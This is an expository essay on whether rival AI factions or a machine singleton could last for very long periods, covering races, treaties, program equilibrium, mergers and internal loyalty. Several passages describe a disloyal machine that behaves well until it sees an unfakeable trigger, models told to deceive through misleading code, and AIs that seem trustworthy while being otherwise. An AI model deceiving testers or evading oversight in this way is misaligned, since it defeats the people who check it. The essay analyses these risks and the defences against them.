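According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such pacts can sometimes prevent a race without an outside enforcer.

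Experiments suggest that falling behind still strongly tempts players to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing a simple race were more likely to choose unsafe development, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and leading language models followed more extreme policies than people did. In both experiments an accident hurt only the player who took the risk, so neither shows how people or models behave when one player's accident could kill everyone.

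### The race for the stars

Even if rivals run out of things to invent, they may still compete for territory. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) analyses a wave of colonies spreading outward from one star. Each colony grows using its star's resources, then launches "seeds", ships that can start new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whichever seed lands first. The colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them.

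A colony that is growing fast gains more by waiting to launch its seeds, because it can launch many more later. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction in flight, colonies at the frontier should wait until their growth begins to slow, then launch almost all their seeds at about the same time.

Suppose colonies at the frontier could keep up with the wave and still increase in number. Some could give up a little of that increase to leave earlier or fly farther, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until the frontier colonies have no growth left to trade for speed. By then, only one seed per colony survives on average to settle a new star, so if a colony launches a million seeds, all but about one are lost. The contest model gives a similar result when there are very many rivals, who use up almost the whole prize in competing for it.

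This can happen even if no colonist wants it. Colonists who prefer to build a permanent home fall behind, and the frontier fills with the descendants of those who cared most about speed. Stragglers who keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up, so few colonists stay far behind the frontier for long. The colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth and leave those that are slower to exploit, which might include most starlight and the mass of the stars. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, along with an occasional sapling.

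The unused resources could support later colonists with different values. Hanson acknowledges that the analysis barely covers such slower waves, or colonies that agree on property rights. If a second wave left the same star at about the same time and travelled at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half as much space. Hanson (2008) later argued that our descendants' use of space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that controlled the first launches could prevent the race, provided it could still control the colonies after they left.

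### When competition replaces choice

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land. Their larger populations tended to win fights over territory, and the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

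Digital minds might change much faster, because they could copy and modify themselves. Those that worked harder or claimed more space would multiply, and features that didn't help them compete might disappear. Bostrom suggests that in an extreme case, even consciousness could disappear. Machines would still exist, but there might be nothing left that their makers valued.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. Independent powers could agree to avoid them, much as fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them without an outside enforcer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors.

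He finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three. If he is right, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight.

A world government would also have to last. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would leave nearly all of the future open to competition.

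### Weapons that copy themselves

An arms race might leave behind weapons that keep fighting after their builders have made peace or died. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of possible reasons why we see no aliens, includes the "Deadly Probes" hypothesis, in which self-replicating probes are weapons created deliberately or by accident. Such a probe would travel to another star and build copies of itself from the material there.

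Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilizations would choose not to build self-replicating probes because the probes would be dangerous. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that a ban would hold, because civilizations are rarely united and a few individuals might be enough to break it. This is a point in favour of a singleton, which could at least try to police everyone within its reach.

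Forgan modelled what might happen if copying errors turned some probes into predators that take other probes apart for materials. With *R* prey and *P* predators around a star, the basic equations are:

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *fPR* − *gP*

Prey multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the largest number the star can support, and predators destroy them at a rate set by *d*. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by *f*, and die at rate *g*. When both populations are steady, the number of prey is *R* = *g*/*f*. With the values from one of Forgan's single-star tests, predators hold the prey to about 1,000 around a star that could support 20,000.

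That is a loss of 95 percent, but not extinction. Forgan then linked 500 stars so that both kinds of probe could travel between them. The populations sometimes stabilized and sometimes kept rising and falling, but many prey survived in every version.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that the predators could probably still use asteroids and other raw materials, so they would not need to spare any prey. In the corrected model the predators drive the original probes to extinction, but the total number of machines continues to grow. Some of the originals might escape for a time. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predators start later and must also stop to copy themselves, so they can't catch an expanding frontier in every direction. The prey would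 lose this advantage once they ran out of new space.

In these models, predators can't easily empty a galaxy of machines, but that doesn't show that a civilization would survive, because the predators might have no minds. The models also cover random copying errors, not weapons that an intelligent enemy could design to be faster than their targets. The targets could design better defences too, and the models don't show which side would win.

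### Could a balance of power last?

Wasted resources and changing values are the effects of rivalry least likely to kill every mind. Dangerous inventions are a more serious threat. If every race carried the 42 percent risk of disaster from the table and each disaster killed everyone, a civilization would have about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving ten races.

But the number of dangerous inventions may be limited. Hanson considers it plausible that technology will stop changing once physical laws are well known and engineers have explored a very wide range of designs. Most of the risk from technology races would then come early, and a multipolar society that survived this period might last much longer than its early record suggested.

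A balance of power would be most stable with at least three powers. If one of five equal powers absorbs a neighbour, it controls two-fifths of the total strength, and the other three can still outmatch it if they act together. With only two powers, a single conquest ends the balance. In the contest model, adding powers also increases waste, though a society can survive this.

An advantage for defence would help even more. If two rivals each hold half of a territory, each can put resources into defending its own half and attacking the other. When attack and defence are equally effective, the rivals use up resources worth half of the territory's value. They use up 18 percent if one unit of defence is as effective as nine units of attack, and about 2 percent if it is as effective as 99. Even at 99 to 1, a defender would lose one contest in a hundred, so one power might eventually take everything.

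Long-lasting defence has some precedent. Assadi notes that the people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies even more completely. A faction with peaceful goals might therefore compete hard at first, then turn to what it values once its rivals can no longer threaten it. But Assadi thinks it is unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence or attack.

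Deterrence can protect a weak power even when its defences are poor. North Korea's economic output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A machine faction with hidden weapons might survive beside a much richer rival in the same way.

Over a billion years, deterrence is less reliable than defence. It leaves each side able to destroy the other and works only if neither ever does. Even one failure every million years would be too many, because the first might kill everyone. Where defence is strong, an attacker that breaks through one border still has to overcome all the others. Machine factions would therefore probably last much longer if they could not destroy each other than if only fear stopped them.

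## Whether rival machines could make a lasting peace or merge

Strong defences and threats of retaliation make war less attractive, but they don't settle the rivals' dispute. Machine factions might do better with an agreement that neither side could later break. States find such agreements hard to make, partly because nobody can inspect a government's future intentions. A machine's program determines what it will do, so a rival could in principle find out by reading the program. Two machines could also build a third to a design they both accept.

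### Programs that read each other

The standard test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player gets 1 point more by defecting, so two self-interested players defect and get 1 each. Fearon's two gunslingers face this kind of choice.

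*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both players cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a "program equilibrium".

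Cooperation between selfish players normally depends on the threat of later retaliation, which a decisive surprise attack removes. Here the punishment comes in the same move as the cheating, so it works even if the players never meet again. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many other outcomes in any game with any number of players, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others acted to hurt it. Such programs don't guarantee a good outcome, though. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so rivals still have to settle on the better pair of programs.

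The exact-copy program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would defect against a copy with only a comment added to the code, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

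An alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's rules of proof never prove anything false. But two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. If a formal system can prove that "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *S* had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *S* would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *S*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their designers wrote them in different programming languages.

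FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful and designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Programs like PrudentBot could keep the peace among factions that can retaliate, but they would not protect a faction that never retaliates.

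Real machines can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that give up after checking every proof up to a certain length. A bounded FairBot still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough. Another program defects only if it proves the other will defect. This rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, but two copies of the program defect against each other, because Löb's theorem gives them a proof of mutual defection. If its limit is only ten characters, the program can't prove even that one written to always defect will do so, so it cooperates and is exploited. Factions could therefore read each other's programs in full and still misjudge how the programs would interact.

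Programs could also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. If each program always simulates the other, the process never ends, because each simulation contains another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for programs to cooperate by mutual simulation that avoids this, and argued that it takes less computation than searching for proofs.

Rivals would probably know only part of each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this case and found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for repeated games after reading their opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive, including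 through misleading code, did not score much better than their opponents. That is mildly encouraging, but the programs were short and the opponent always saw the real code.

A treaty between factions would also have to hold over time. Reading a rival's program today is little help if the rival can replace it tomorrow, which is the commitment problem again. The inspected program would have to control its own replacement and every weapon the faction owns.

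### Merging into one successor

Rival machines could merge so that they no longer have to trust each other's future behaviour. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information. If they merge, they have to supervise employees whose interests differ from the firm's.

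Two AIs might merge without that drawback by building a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and physical assets. Each would need to check the successor only while they were building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. If this is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, leaving no rising faction that could break its promises to a declining one.

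Minds that can't combine in this way could each rewrite their goals to match a shared one and have a trusted third party check that everyone had done so. Dai notes that this process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check the last merger.

Dai has also described a route to unity that doesn't require AIs to combine their goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, copies of one AI that serve the same person can coordinate easily, so they profitably take over much larger parts of an economy than any company now owns.

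Each side's share in a merger would depend on its goals as well as its weight. Suppose the successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and each faction values every extra star as much as the last. A star then counts for more when used for A, so the successor gives A all of them, and B would never agree to the merger. If instead each faction values every doubling of its resources equally, the successor chooses A's share *x* to maximize 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.6 and leaves B with 40 percent of the stars.

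Some goals are hard to combine in a merged AI, whatever weight each is given. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn at least 60 percent into staples. Neither values anything short of its target. A successor that valued both goals equally would pursue whichever was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. That AI might accept a successor that first tossed a fair coin to choose between the goals. But standard decision theory doesn't allow an agent to prefer a coin toss to both outcomes it could produce, so Dai concludes that two "rational" AIs might be able to merge only into an "irrational" one.

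Different beliefs can also discourage a merger. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it expects to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance of being right. Trying one would then be worth only 1.35, less than the dollar, so the successor would leave the safe shut. Each AI would therefore prefer not to merge.

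*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) works out how the successor should weigh the parties' goals when their beliefs differ. Fixed weights can leave both parties worse off, by their own estimates, than weights that shift with events. Suppose the weights start equal and something happens that A thought 90 percent likely and B thought 10 percent likely. The successor would then give A's goal nine times as much weight as B's. Both parties can accept this in advance because each expects its own predictions to do better. One of them may end up with very little, but by then it has no separate forces to rebel with.

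The parties must still agree on the starting weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) warns that if a jointly owned AI isn't attractive enough to each party, they may build separate machines that compete. If two evenly matched factions would each lose a tenth of the stake in a war, both do better with any successor that gives each of them between 40 and 60 percent. They still have a fifth of the stake to argue over. Clifton's rivals could still end up at war because each commits in advance to demanding 60 percent.

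A faction might also change its own goals before the talks. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes alien AIs that rewrite their goals to become more attractive partners. As each becomes more intelligent, the others fear that it will find better ways to betray them, so it uses much of its new ability to seem trustworthy, whether or not it is. The essay suggests that competition might eventually give such AIs nearly identical goals, which would make a merger much easier.

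### A jointly built enforcer

Factions that want to stay separate could build a machine to police an agreement between them. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that rivals with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They see this as a possible solution to commitment problems.

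The enforcer might not need to be very strong. In the earlier example, the rising faction, once strong, would get 0.35 per period by keeping a permanent deal but 0.5 by fighting (its 0.6 chance of winning minus the 0.1 it loses by fighting), so it would break the deal. Now suppose an enforcer sides with the victim whenever a deal is broken. If this cuts the faction's chance of winning to below 0.45, it would get less than 0.35 by fighting and would do better to keep the deal.

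The factions would have to build the enforcer before power shifted, and it would have to keep pace with the rising faction's growth. It would also have to stay loyal to the agreement, a problem it shares with any machine singleton. The agreement itself might contain a mistake, and an enforcer that refused all amendments would keep that mistake in force. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments made by AI systems can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high.

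### Checking what a rival has built

None of these arrangements works unless a faction can prove that the program it shows is the one that controls its forces. A hardware enclave, which is a protected part of a chip, already partly solves this problem. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an enclave prevents a computer's owner from reading a user's data or secretly substituting different code. Two parties can agree in advance on the code it will run and use it, for example, to learn which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. Machine factions could compare their fleets in the same way, but they would have to trust the chip's maker and find a way to verify the figures they entered.

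Arms control offers a precedent for physical inspection. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American products in Utah. *if you can't trust then verify* uses this case to argue that a treaty can work without trust, but says computers would probably be harder to check. A missile's minimum size limits which containers inspectors need to check, but the same rack of computers can run both permitted and forbidden programs.

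Inspection can also reveal too much. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes this problem in the nuclear test-ban talks. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would have helped, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

A faction might pass every inspection and still have a hidden reserve. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies programs that decide whether to reveal private information according to what the other players' programs will do. Such programs could help a faction that is willing to disclose its forces but fears an attack if it does, though they would not prove that it had disclosed everything.

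Small reserves might not matter much. If two equal factions each hid 5 percent of all resources, their successor would start with the other 90 percent, 18 times as much as either reserve. A reserve would be dangerous if it could grow unseen or held a weapon able to destroy the successor.

Handing over the assets is risky too, because whichever side disarms first is briefly at the other's mercy. To limit this risk, each faction could transfer a hundredth of its assets at a time. No single step would then change the odds of victory much, and according to Powell, the danger comes from large, sudden changes.

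### Is a divided society only a stage?

If merger is difficult but possible, a multipolar society that lasts long enough may be almost certain to merge eventually. Forethought's report gives the general argument that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will enter one sooner or later. The arithmetic is the same as for a constant hazard rate, with entry into the stable state in place of destruction.

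A divided society may also destroy itself before it merges. If the chance of merger is 1 in 1,000 per year and the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000, merger comes first with probability 0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001), or about 91 percent. The average wait until one or the other happens is about 900 years, and only about one society in 60,000 is still divided and alive after 10,000 years. The probability that merger comes first depends on the ratio of the two rates, so making both a thousand times smaller would lengthen the wait but leave the 91 percent unchanged.

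The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In the last row, singletons never die while united but have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of breaking up into rival factions.

| Assumption | End as singletons | End as stable divided societies | End in destruction | Average time to reach that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger 1 in 1,000; destruction 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 909 years |
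| Merger only 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5,000 years |
| As in the first row, but a divided society can also become stable, at 1 in 1,000 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 476 years |
| As in the first row, but singletons can break up, at 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 110,000 years |

If singletons can break up, unity only delays destruction. Each divided period carries a one-in-eleven chance of destruction, so a society goes through eleven of them on average, with ten periods of unity in between. It lasts an average of 110,000 years, compared with 10,000 if it could never merge. For that average to reach a billion years, singletons would have to last about a hundred million years each, on average, before breaking up.

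A divided society might become stable if defence became strong enough, or if its members moved too far apart to fight or unite. In one example of lock-in from Forethought's report, many independent groups send colonists in different directions and overall coordination becomes permanently impossible. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists a multipolar order among the stable outcomes of a transition to advanced AI, alongside control by one power and catastrophe. So even if unstable states end in stable ones, that doesn't determine which stable state will result.

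It also depends on the yearly chance of merger staying fixed. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000 but halves every century, only about 13 percent of societies ever merge, even if nothing destroys them first. Forethought's report replies that a society has already stabilized to some degree if merger and every other stable outcome have become permanently unlikely. The chance of merger could also rise after a disaster. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars and suggests that another catastrophe might increase support for a singleton. If so, the wars most likely to bring about a merger might also carry the highest risk of destroying the society.

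Sceptics doubt that divided orders are as unstable as the argument assumes. A discussion on LessWrong, *pause at least after unipolarity*, cites Richard Ngo's suggestion that unity seems natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. It also recalls Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that by 2000 the world would have a global war, a world government or a collapse in population. Russell was wrong, but that is weak evidence about very long periods, because at the rates in the first row of the table, a divided society has about a 95 percent chance of going fifty years without merging or being destroyed.

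### When a treaty becomes a singleton

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Suppose two factions build an enforcer strong enough to help defeat whichever of them breaks their treaty, but weak enough that they could defeat it together. They could jointly repeal the treaty, so they remain the highest authorities and the society is still multipolar. If they couldn't defeat the enforcer even together, it could prevent threats to its own supremacy. If the treaty also fixed each faction's territory, the enforcer would control a major feature of its domain. The society would then have a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if the factions otherwise ran their own affairs.

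A treaty can also meet the definition without an enforcer. If every faction ran programs that punished any breach, and no faction could safely replace its programs, the result would be close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code.

One person might therefore say that only a singleton can bring lasting peace, and another that a multipolar society can do it by treaty, even though both expect the same machines to enforce the same rules. They would have no reason to disagree about how long the arrangement would last. Its design would still matter, because factions that can jointly overrule their enforcer can correct it if it goes wrong, but can also dismantle it and become rivals again.

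## How a machine singleton could hold together from within

A singleton has no equally strong rival, but some of the trillions of machines it may contain could turn against it. Few human governments have lasted even a few centuries, so anyone who expects a machine government to last a billion years has to explain what would be different.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

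### Why human governments fall

Some governments fall because outsiders interfere. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a government without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought's report cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A government that ruled everyone within reach would face neither threat unless it encountered aliens.

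Governments also change when leaders die and their successors want something different. Caplan considers this by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A machine ruler need not age, and it could survive accidents and assassinations by keeping copies of itself in many places. However, the report also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. If that is right, dictators usually lose power for other reasons before old age, so not ageing may help a machine ruler less than it seems.

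A government's own supporters often bring it down. Soldiers and police can launch a coup, or stand aside while others do. AGI could remove this danger if a government replaced every essential supporter with a machine that shared its goals. Rebels could not win over an army of such machines, so they would have to defeat it.

New technology has also changed what societies value. Farming encouraged hierarchy, and printing helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would end once there was nothing important left to invent. Forethought's report adds that a government with overwhelming power could survive such changes before then, because no invention is likely to make a weak group strong enough to overthrow it.

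If these arguments are right, a singleton's survival depends mainly on whether the machines that replace its human supporters start with the right goals and keep them.

### Storing a goal for a billion years

Writing preserves a goal poorly because readers often can't ask the writers how it applies to a new case, as when a new technology creates a dilemma that the people who wrote the Bible never considered. Forethought's report proposes storing the goal as a mind instead, either a newly designed AI or an emulation (software that reproduces a particular human brain). When an unclear case arose, the government would start a fresh copy of this mind and ask it to judge.

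Hardware faults could corrupt the stored mind, but copies can correct each other. Suppose three copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of getting a given binary digit wrong, and the system accepts whatever most of them agree on. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. Extra copies reduce it very quickly:

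| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million |
| 21 | about 3 in 100 quadrillion |

Suppose the system compares the copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. Five copies would preserve the digit for about 100,000 years on average. With 21 copies, the chance of losing it within a billion years would be about 1 in 30 million. With 41 copies, even a mind of ten thousand trillion digits would have only about a 2 in a million chance of losing any of them in a billion years. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

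Calculations are harder to protect, because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest remedy is to run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. The amount of hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a reliable calculation of *w* steps takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations. A calculation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million.

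These figures assume that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the copies must be in different places. Even that doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

Error correction protects a machine's data and can ensure that it runs its program exactly, but the machine may still reach a terrible decision by following that program.

### Keeping the machines loyal

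A machine's goals might drift as it learns. Human goals seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AGI's goals are similar, learning a new fact or skill could occasionally change them. A machine's goals also depend on the concepts it uses to describe the world, and those concepts may change too. According to Forethought's report, such drift could be extremely rare, but nobody can be confident of this.

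A government could limit drift by regularly resetting its machines to a tested state. Suppose each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting in any year. Without resets, about 63 percent would have drifted after a thousand years. With yearly resets, only about 1 in 2,000 would be drifted at any moment, because a machine that drifts does so, on average, halfway through the year before its next reset.

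Frequent resets don't suit work that takes years to learn, such as scientific research. For these jobs, the report proposes supervision by copies with less exposure to whatever might change their goals. A researcher might spend years on a problem, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisors might miss subtle mistakes, but they would mainly need to prevent catastrophes.

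For the most important decisions, the government could start many fresh copies of the original mind and describe the case to each one differently, with the arguments in a different order. A majority vote would cancel out random differences between them. If the copies still could not agree, a cautious government could choose a safe but unambitious option and keep its machines away from the argument that had caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or stop all technological progress, which would protect the original goal even if that goal was a mistake.

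Simulated crises could reveal whether a machine would betray the government. But a disloyal machine might behave well until it received a signal that testers could not fake. One example in Forethought's report is the factors of an enormous number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product can be practically impossible. A machine that waited to see the factors of one such number before rebelling would therefore pass every test.

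The report suggests placing a machine under supervision whenever it receives an input of this kind. Inspectors could also examine its internal workings for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested. The inspectors might drift too if they encountered the same arguments as the machine, but even a few who noticed the problem could have everyone involved reset.

All of this assumes that someone can give a machine the intended goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a singleton has to solve only an easier version of this problem. Human-level machines would be enough, their goals would only need to be close to the intended ones, and a government without competitors could use very slow and expensive methods to check them.

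### How many traitors a government can survive

Supervision and voting fail if too many of the supervisors and voters are disloyal. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many traitors a group can tolerate. In its example, generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

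Three generals can't guarantee this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander's order was to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. A has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, B has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

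Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can coordinate even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has heard. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three orders each loyal lieutenant hears are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and hear the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

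In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to survive *f* traitors. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each play the parts of about a third of its members and so survive one traitor, which is impossible. The method also requires many messages. A single order takes 9 with four members and one traitor, 156 with seven members and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten members and three traitors.

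Traitors are much less dangerous if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders is easy to expose. The loyal members can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. If they also want to decide by majority vote, they must outnumber the traitors, so a group with *f* traitors needs at least 2*f* + 1 members. Lamport gives the same figure for signed messages in a note on an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport.

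These limits are easy to stay within if traitors are rare and act independently. Suppose 1 in 2,000 machines is disloyal at any moment, as in the example of yearly resets. A council of four using unsigned messages would contain too many traitors about 1.5 times in a million. If it made one decision a year, traitors could sabotage about 1,500 of its decisions over a billion years. A council of 100, which can survive 33 traitors, would practically never have too many.

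Even a council with few traitors can make bad decisions, because the method only ensures that loyal members act together, and they may all obey the same foolish order. Lamport and colleagues also point out that a majority vote is reliable only if all the voters use the same information. If a faulty radar sends different readings to different computers, even computers that work correctly will produce different results. A split vote among copies that were given different summaries of a case is therefore a sign that the case is difficult, not evidence of a traitor.

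### Factions and superorganisms

A faction is more dangerous than the same number of isolated traitors because its members can act together. Defeating a council of 100 would take 34 conspirators if its messages were unsigned and 50 if they were signed.

Factions could form without any plot if different parts of a government slowly came to interpret its goals differently. Forethought's report therefore leans towards having one central source interpret the goals and building other machines to follow its rulings. A machine in an unfamiliar situation would ask for guidance instead of relying on its own version of the goal. But if the central source made a mistake, it could mislead every machine that follows it. To reduce this risk, the report suggests using several interpreters that settle their differences before they issue a ruling.

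Copies of the same mind might still come into conflict, since each copy of a selfish person's emulation would care about its own happiness. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described "superorganisms", groups of related emulations that would avoid this problem because their members would willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A government could staff its whole army, police force and civil service with copies of one saved mind, deleting each copy after a short time, before its views could change, and replacing it with a fresh one. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to other kinds of intelligent software and compared the result to social insects.

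Shulman expected competition to favour groups of emulations that accepted deletion. These groups could save a worker's mind at its most productive moment and use a fresh copy for every short task. They could also try different kinds of training on millions of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that refused deletion would be less productive and might no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware.

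Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attackers. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could rebuild its members from saved copies, so it might consider the loss no worse than routine deletion.

He thought superorganisms with different aims could police each other through joint inspection teams that included copies from every group. Any member could raise the alarm. Members would send only short, public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so they could not bring home secrets that would help their side attack. If these teams covered the whole world, many superorganisms could form one singleton while keeping different goals. Each group would then depend on the others' inspectors as well as its own.

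*Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists features that make a group resemble a single organism, including low inherited variation among its members, a common fate, and ways of settling conflicts in the group's favour. A group of fresh copies from one saved mind would have almost no inherited variation, but a singleton made of several superorganisms would have much more.

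In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), Hanson responded to Shulman that evolution and human organizations have often created strong loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. He thinks Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that is easy to copy. If values are tangled up with the rest of the mind, parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

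Replacing every worker with a copy of one central mind would prevent this, but it would discard much of what the workers had learned. The mind that is best on average across all jobs may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson argues that contracts, trade and property rights would bring most of the same benefits more cheaply. Emulations could even agree before their creation that their lives would end once they could no longer pay for hardware.

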